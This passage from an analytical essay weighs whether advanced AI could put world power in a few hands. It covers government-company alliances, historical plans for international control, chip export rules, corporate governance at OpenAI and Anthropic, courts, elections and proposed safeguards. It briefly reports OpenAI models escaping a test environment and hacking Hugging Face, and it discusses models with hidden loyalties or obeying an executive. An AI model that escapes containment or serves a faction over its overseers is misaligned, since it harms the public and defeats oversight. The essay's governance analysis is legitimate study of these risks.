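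This resembles an alliance between an elected leader and a leading AI company, one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely to leave a few people in control of the future. The East India Company had a version of this alliance, since the members of Parliament who were supposed to restrain the Company often owned its shares.

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has warned about such alliances for years. In a 2019 essay, "Countering Nationalist Oligarchy", he described a form of government in which economic and political power feed each other while leaders keep popular support with appeals to the nation. In 2020 he disputed large technology companies' claim to be national champions, arguing that a country that relies on a few of them gets less competition and a more fragile supply of technology. His November 2026 essay for *The American Prospect*, "The Oligarchy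 Problem in American Foreign Policy", turns to foreign affairs, where an oligarchy can do particular damage because presidents have more freedom abroad than at home and the foreigners affected have no vote. The pressure on the Gambia to license Starlink is a small example.

There is strong evidence of political spending by AI companies and their leaders. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, and the Pentagon's label followed within weeks. Despite the suspicious timing, the D.C. Circuit found that the contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulation, was the reason for excluding it.

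Many appointees have also worked in the industry they now oversee. Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, worked for Thiel and later for the AI company Scale AI. A government needs people who understand technology, and many of them will have worked in the industry. These appointees' careers show access and shared assumptions, but not that anybody is following a former employer's orders. Michael, the former Uber executive, led the case against an AI company, which is a reason not to assume that appointees do this.

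The government has also acquired a direct financial interest in some companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. That month Trump also called for Intel's chief executive to resign. About two weeks later the government took a stake of roughly 10% in Intel, and the chief executive kept his job. The state had more bargaining power than the companies in these cases, but the deals also gave it a reason to want them to prosper.

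The accord fits this pattern fairly well. Trump could tell worried voters that he had acted, and the companies avoided binding rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also supported the rapid expansion of data centres, despite opposition from nearby residents. A merger of interests should produce bargains like this, in which both parties gain and much of the burden falls on people who took no part in the bargain. But an ordinary compromise between a government and an industry can look the same, so one bargain is weak evidence of a merger.

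The quarrel between Trump and Musk in June 2025 is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the merger theory. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. The alliance broke down in a few days, so it was hardly a single ruling group. But neither man carried out his threat, which suggests that SpaceX and the government depended on each other too much to separate.

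Voters can also disrupt such an alliance. Democrats take control of Congress in January and can then investigate contracts and withhold money. Trump's term ends in 2029. A merger would become much more dangerous if the companies could help a president stay in office, or if they were so useful that every president made the same bargain.

### The dispute that would tell us most

A better test of step 2 would need a company that the government cannot quickly replace, a government demand that would seriously harm the company, and a public refusal by the company. None of the cases so far combines all three. Ukraine was a foreign state with little power over SpaceX, Anthropic had competitors, Ant never openly refused an order, and Musk withdrew his threat before anyone had to respond.

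SpaceX's plans make such a dispute fairly easy to imagine. Suppose that in 2029 the Pentagon urgently needs 20 launches for a new satellite network, and SpaceX wants the same rockets to launch its orbital data centres. The government could invoke the Defense Production Act. If SpaceX then launched the satellites on the government's terms, even a nearly irreplaceable company would have obeyed the state. If officials dropped the demand because they feared losing other launches, that would be the best evidence so far for step 2. If the president waived the demand soon after a large donation from Musk, the merger theory would best explain the outcome.

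The accord may produce a weaker test much sooner. Once the auditors start work, one may find a company's controls inadequate just before the company releases a profitable model. The administration would then have to decide whether to demand a delay, and the company whether to accept one. Most of these companies have close competitors, so the result would show more about whether the government is willing to use its power than about whether it still has that power.

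## Would the result be one world authority or several blocs?

If an American president and a few AI companies merged their interests, they would still govern only one country, but step 3 of the argument requires authority over all the others. Twice in the last century, politicians and scientists expected a new technology (first aircraft, then the atomic bomb) to make a world authority necessary, but the world stayed divided both times.

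### Plans for an international air force

Between the world wars, many Europeans feared that bombers would destroy their cities. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes proposals to hand bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League would have run an airline and used its own air force to enforce international law and disarmament, while countries would have kept only light aircraft. The planners included airliners because governments could convert them for war (Zaidi, *The Shape of Things to Come*, 2021).

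These plans probably came closer to an armed, technocratic world government than anything a technology company has proposed. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, supporters trusted internationally minded officials, aviators and other technical experts to run the new bodies, which would have used force to suppress threats to peace.

Interest in an international air force peaked around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, but governments could not agree on who would control it. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that many planners imagined their own country's squadrons flying under an international flag. Every country also claimed sovereignty over its airspace, as the American Historical Association's *Does anybody own the air?* explains. Britain wanted to keep the option of bombing rebels in its empire. Germany left the conference and the League of Nations in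 October 1933 and rearmed, which gave its neighbours another reason to keep their bombers.

The idea of an international air force returned during the Second World War. In *Air Power for a United Nations*, Zaidi (2021) finds that some American supporters hoped it would keep the enlarged aircraft industry in work, while British ones hoped to police the world jointly with the United States. The UN Charter still requires members to keep air force units ready for joint action, but each member first had to agree with the Security Council on what forces it would supply, and none has ever done so.

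### The Baruch Plan for atomic energy

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, supporters of international control turned their attention to atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how their ideas became American policy.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, expressed doubt that inspections alone could stop a country from secretly building a bomb. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, carry out all the work that could lead to a bomb, and license civilian power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

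Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN that June. He left mining and refining mostly to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to bar the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing decisions on atomic matters. On paper, no state could then have blocked the authority, so it would have resembled a world government for one technology.

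Instead of Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto remain. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The plan failed partly because of the order of its steps. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, its secret uranium supplies and its secret scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both first. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

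Neither government much wanted the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and by the middle of 1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many of them expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

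David Lilienthal, who had helped write the first plan for international control of atomic energy, said in 1963 that he and his colleagues had become obsessed with finding "a Single Solution for the Atom". People who expect AI to force the world under one government may be making the same mistake. One failure can't prove that, but the attempt failed even though conditions in 1946 were unusually favourable. A world war had just ended, people had seen what the bomb could do, and the only country that had it was offering to give it up. AI is also harder to bring under one owner, because private companies develop it and far more people know how it works.

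### American chip controls

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025, against 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. On these figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for countries would be at least 75² + 14² = 5,821, more than three times the highest estimate for company ownership. The country shares are based on where data centres are located. Some may be foreign-owned, but the host government can still tax or seize them.

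The US government has used this position since 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around the existing restrictions.

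Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs an American licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

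12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 0.04% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. The rule applies anywhere in the world, even when the chips are already inside a foreign product. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a US licence to buy chips that Amazon could install in Malaysia without one. This puts smaller countries more firmly under American control and gives American companies an advantage there.

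The effect on China is less certain. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost foreign data centres entirely. But the controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips in 2025 at only 1 to 4% of the American total, despite more than $150 billion of state support since 2014. If China eventually succeeds, the controls will have helped create a second supply chain that Washington can't cut off.

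American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it has now rescinded most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased reviews of some chip sales to China in January 2026. By May the government was stressing that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences too, according to Quartz (2026). A world authority that changed its rules this often would give everyone else good reason to look for other suppliers.

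### Accusations that Chinese labs copy American models

Chip controls do not stop a lab from learning from a rival's finished model. In *distillation*, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026).

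Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

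Copying spreads power, since it lets a country with fewer chips stay close behind the leader. But if the American official is right, the gap is small partly because American companies sell access to their best models. If a lab kept its best model to itself, rivals could not distil it. The lab would lose the revenue from selling access, however, so companies are unlikely to do this for long unless they expect to gain more by keeping the model secret.

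### Pax Silica and the compute coalition

The United States is also building an alliance around the AI supply chain. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), it launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards. India followed in February 2026, at a ceremony where the American ambassador said the coalition "will define the 21st century economic and technological order" (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). In June, the European Commission announced that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

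By August there were 25 signatories, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the AI statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is also the Trump administration's position at home.

Pax Silica groups smaller states around the United States, but it does not give Washington the power to make their laws, and it gives them little protection from Washington. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later Washington added it to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

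Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a broader *compute coalition* of democracies, an informal network whose members would speed up one another's data-centre projects, invest together in minerals, and share safety research. They argue that the United States cannot build enough data centres alone because of local opposition and a shortage of electricity. Relying on the Gulf would be risky, since in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

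The coalition would spread data centres more widely than Pax Silica does, which would give the host countries some bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a group of countries with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could do real damage by threatening to switch it off, as oil exporters can by cutting production. They still want the United States to lead, and most of the chips and models would presumably be American. The proposal would therefore enlarge the American bloc and strengthen its junior members, but it wouldn't make them independent.

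### National programmes for sovereign AI

Many governments now want *sovereign AI*, meaning AI they can run and control without depending on another country. France has announced €109 billion of investment, and the EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would hold about 500,000 chips in total, whereas OpenAI alone was already using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips a year ago, though the EU's chips will probably be better than H100s. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun by June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced them.

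Other programmes mostly bring in foreign companies. India offers a 20-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators, and Britain offers cheaper electricity and faster planning approval in its AI Growth Zones. The host government can inspect these data centres, tax them and insist on local partners. But the country still needs chips from abroad, and a model running in these data centres will fall behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

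These programmes spread data centres far more than they spread control. A country gains more independence if it also runs open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. But the best of these are Chinese, so a government that wants to keep up with the frontier still depends on one of the two leading countries to publish the next version. Some middle powers are trying to avoid that dependence by working together. France and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are pursuing a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

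### What global governance of AI exists

Most global AI governance is voluntary. At a UN summit in 2024, members had little interest in an ambitious new institution and little money to fund one. They did agree to a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue.

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules.

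Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, reporting of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Process | Stage in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
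| UN scientific panel | First convened in July 2026 | None, because it only gives advice |
| UN policy dialogue | Governments discuss policy | None |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Experts have two years to draft rules | None yet, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding |
| Manchester Compact | Britain will seek it while it chairs the G20 in 2027 | None yet, because it is only a proposal |
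| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binds countries that ratify it |

Even the one treaty in the table leaves out national defence. A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be a considerable achievement, but nobody is proposing to let a global body overrule the United States or China on AI in general. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it. That record is discouraging for anyone hoping to create a world authority over AI by agreement.

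### Why authority and power are in different places

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) thinks the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of political will. Maas often writes about what "we" should do to govern AI, and Chesterman objects that there is no such "we". States can regulate markets and restrict chips, but a few private companies decide which models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release them. Chesterman concludes that states' authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most".

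His best example is the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights, because the companies were not parties to the agreement. Participation is also uneven among states. In 2024 the UN found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

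The mismatch between legal authority and influence over AI companies seems much worse for some governments than for others. Kenya has full legal authority over its territory and almost no influence over what OpenAI builds. The United States and China can give orders to companies based in their territory, arrest their managers and block their supplies. So if AI power does come under political control, these two governments are far better placed than the UN to exercise that control, which suggests several blocs rather than one world authority.

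Chesterman also argues that major changes in world institutions need a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. An AI disaster might make governments accept an authority they now reject, as Thiel fears. But the world wars produced institutions that powerful states could ignore or veto, so a crisis alone would probably not be enough to create a single world authority.

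### If one bloc's lead became decisive

Blocs may not last if one becomes far stronger than the others. The United States hosts about 5.4 times as much advanced AI compute as China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the quality gap between American and Chinese models is roughly the earlier estimate that closed models are 1.7 times as capable as open ones. Multiplying the two, AI in the United States would do about nine times as much work as AI in China. If an intelligence explosion raised the advantage per chip to 32 times, as in the earlier example, it would do about 170 times as much.

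A gap that large might give the leading bloc a decisive strategic advantage. The country that led the bloc could then give orders to its allies as well as its enemies. This is a better reason to expect a single world authority than anything in today's diplomacy, because the leading country would not need a treaty.

The years of American nuclear monopoly are the closest test so far. Several American generals and columnists wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten war. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The government never tried it. Americans were tired of war, and the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947.

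Superintelligence might not have the same limits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. A government with a large lead in AI might also expect to win without a war, so public exhaustion would restrain it less.

Rivals would have to act before the lead became decisive. As Forethought suggests, they could withhold what the leader needs to make chips. China dominates the processing of many critical minerals, and the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control equipment or factories that the United States could not quickly replace. America's allies might therefore be better able than China to stop the United States, if they were willing.

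An embargo would quickly stop growth in computing power but would leave existing chips running. A lab whose compute quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would end that year with only a quarter as much if it lost the year's deliveries. But data centres replace their chips only every three to six years, so a project that already had enough chips could ignore the embargo until they needed replacing.

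Rivals could also threaten war. Iran has shown that a much weaker country can hit an American company's data centres, though striking data centres on American soil would be far more dangerous. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so the United States would have to take an ultimatum from either seriously until it was confident it could disarm them. Each side would have a reason to move first, as supporters of preventive war argued in the 1940s.

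Embargoes and threats both depend on noticing the lead in time. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners, although few questions mattered more to them.

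## Could anyone hold such power to account?

Foreign governments may notice a dangerous lead too late, but shareholders, trustees, judges, regulators and voters also have some power over the people who run AI companies. Step 5 of the argument, that nobody can remove or correct the rulers, would require all these groups to fail. A practical test is to ask who could dismiss the person in charge or overrule their decisions.

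### Founders' extra votes

In most listed companies, shareholders can replace the board and the board can replace the chief executive. Some founders avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes, as Musk does at SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta but owns only about an eighth of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

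Extra votes let founders ignore both investors who want quick profits and those who think the company is taking reckless risks. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, or sue if directors break the law, but they can't vote Musk or Zuckerberg out.

### OpenAI's controlling foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of the company that makes ChatGPT. According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a special share lets the foundation do so even if it sells its 26% stake. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, a power that the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on before OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

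The foundation is less independent than this suggests. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, lists 11 directors on its board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. To overrule the company's board, the foundation would need the votes of several directors who sit on both. The agreement with California required OpenAI to add one director from outside the company's board within a year, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The foundation also gains when the company's value rises, because it holds shares and rights to shares that were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

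The best-known attempt by a board to dismiss the head of a leading AI lab also took place at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could make that power useless by leaving. If AI did most of the staff's work, their threat to leave would matter much less. That could make it easier for a board to dismiss a chief executive, unless the AI obeyed the chief executive.

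### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control among several groups. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the arrangement, based on the final prospectus.

| Group | Who chooses its members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | Its members are the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of general shareholder votes, enough to elect three of the seven directors |
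| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal | Elects the other four directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | Anyone can buy in | Cast the other 49.9% of general votes |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | They invested in the company | Have no general vote, though Amazon and Google own about 28% between them |

If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. While all seven remain, any four can decide a general vote.

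The trust is the main check on them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could try to stop these actions only through the directors it had chosen.

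A vacancy can weaken even that power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore have decided the outcome if the board had split three against three.

Shareholders may also be able to override the trustees. Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from the new prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has appointed directors but has never publicly tried to replace them against the founders' wishes, so its strength in a serious dispute is unknown.

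Both Anthropic and OpenAI are *public benefit corporations*, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not the people the purpose is supposed to benefit. In a listed company, shareholders never need more than $2 million of shares between them to sue.

### Courts, regulators and state laws

Competition cases move much more slowly than AI. The US Department of Justice sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, after TikTok had changed the market. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a five-year case against an AI lab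 could easily end with a ruling on a market that no longer exists.

Competition law also does little to help people when an automated system wrongly refuses them a job or a loan. Marciniak argues that private companies come closest to governing when a service is essential, hard to replace and opaque, and when nobody can get its decisions reviewed. Breaking up a monopoly would mainly make the service easier to replace. The EU's AI Act covers more of the problem. It requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks.

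Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, or 6% of what it plans to invest this year. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which may be a stronger deterrent, but neither power would let it replace a company's leaders.

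American states have smaller penalties. A California law in force since January 2026 makes leading AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1 million for about 35 minutes of computing power. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

State attorneys general have stronger powers under older laws. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alabama's attorney general announced an inquiry in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California then subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and so did Delaware (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe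 of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Both states have extra leverage because they also enforce the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. These inquiries can force companies to disclose what happened, but it is too early to say whether they will change how the companies behave.

In a much more drastic case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to stop them developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about danger to humanity. The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property,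 which will be difficult when the main harm they fear is in the future. If the nonprofits won, a single state court could halt this work at five of the world's leading developers, though not at their Chinese competitors.

### Elections and AI companies' money

Voters elect the people who can regulate AI companies, though not the people who run them. The industry has two rival networks of *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI is another large donor. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

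AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent roughly $23 million on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

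The spending had even less effect in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

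This is good evidence that AI companies can't simply buy American elections at present. They were not short of money, since $79 million is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX in two days. They were also spending against each other, and would be harder to beat if they agreed on what they wanted. People outside the United States, who would be most of a world government's subjects, had no say in any of these votes.

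### Agreements among AI companies

If governments are slow, companies could restrain one another by agreement, as they began to do in the White House Accord. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a more ambitious agreement, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under their proposal, labs would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards.

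They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each of them one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push labs towards more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or running a business without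 making it better at predicting text, so the limit would restrain only one way of building a powerful model.

The two companies still seem to want some kind of collective limit, because each fears losing customers if it slows down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company is willing to accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

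American competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to limit their systems' capabilities. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak if the plaintiffs' only evidence is these statements, because competitors can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. If the companies signed a limit on capabilities, future plaintiffs would not have to infer an agreement. The limit might be illegal even if it were intended to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

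Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

There is a strong case for suspicion, because a handful of executives would be making rules for a technology that affects everyone. But unlike an ordinary cartel, a capability limit would hold back the leaders while letting smaller developers catch up, at least until they reached the limit themselves. The danger to competition would come mostly from the safeguards, if only the largest companies could afford them.

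### Selling the best model and training it to obey the law

Cotra proposes two rules to prevent one company from overpowering everyone else. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

In the earlier example, a company has 5% of the world's compute and a model 32 times as capable as anyone else's, so its AI could do about 1.7 times as much work as all other AI combined. If compulsory sales let everyone else use the same model on their own chips, the company's AI could do only about 5% as much work as all other AI combined.

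But timing matters a great deal. Suppose the company spent two months testing each model for safety before selling it, and capability doubled every 0.6 months. Its internal models would still be 2^(2/0.6), or about 10, times as capable as the ones on sale, and could do about half as much work as everyone else's AI. Buyers would also need to be able to download the models, because the company could cut off remote access in a dispute. But thieves and terrorists could then download them too. The rule works best for models that are safe to sell, which may exclude the most powerful ones.

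A model that obeyed the law would refuse to help a chief executive stage a coup, but it would offer less protection against a president who controlled the legislature and changed the law first. Laws also conflict between countries and leave many questions open, so whoever trained the model would have to decide how it should interpret them. Cotra wants internal controls to stop anyone secretly training the model to behave differently.

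Someone outside the company would have to check that it followed both rules. They would need to inspect which models employees use and how the company trained them, which is far more intrusive than a financial audit. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

### Giving several institutions their own AI

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most advanced AI among several institutions, so that no single leader has exclusive access. If a president used AI to hide illegal spending, for example, Congress's auditors could use a comparable system to find it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) develops a similar idea from constitutional law. It treats advanced AI as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and companies, and proposes that each should be able to check the others. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies,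 because it depends on institutions that can already divide power.

The separation would not be real if every branch bought the same model and that model secretly obeyed its developer. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This costs more and gives spies more places to steal models from. It also requires several suppliers with comparable models, so it would be hardest to arrange when one company was far ahead.

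### An interim project run by several democracies

Forethought would accept a single leading project but put a group of democratic governments in charge. It argues that moving from one ruler to representing 100 million people is a much larger gain than extending representation to all 8 billion, and that including every country might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. Countries outside the group would get major benefits and credible promises that the group would respect their sovereignty.

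Forethought prefers to give each member a share of the votes based on its size and then keep that share fixed. If every person had one vote, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. A country of 10 million people that doubled its population every month would overtake one of 340 million in the sixth month. If every country had one vote instead, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much influence per person as the United States. Forethought admits that the fixed shares could eventually become very unfair.

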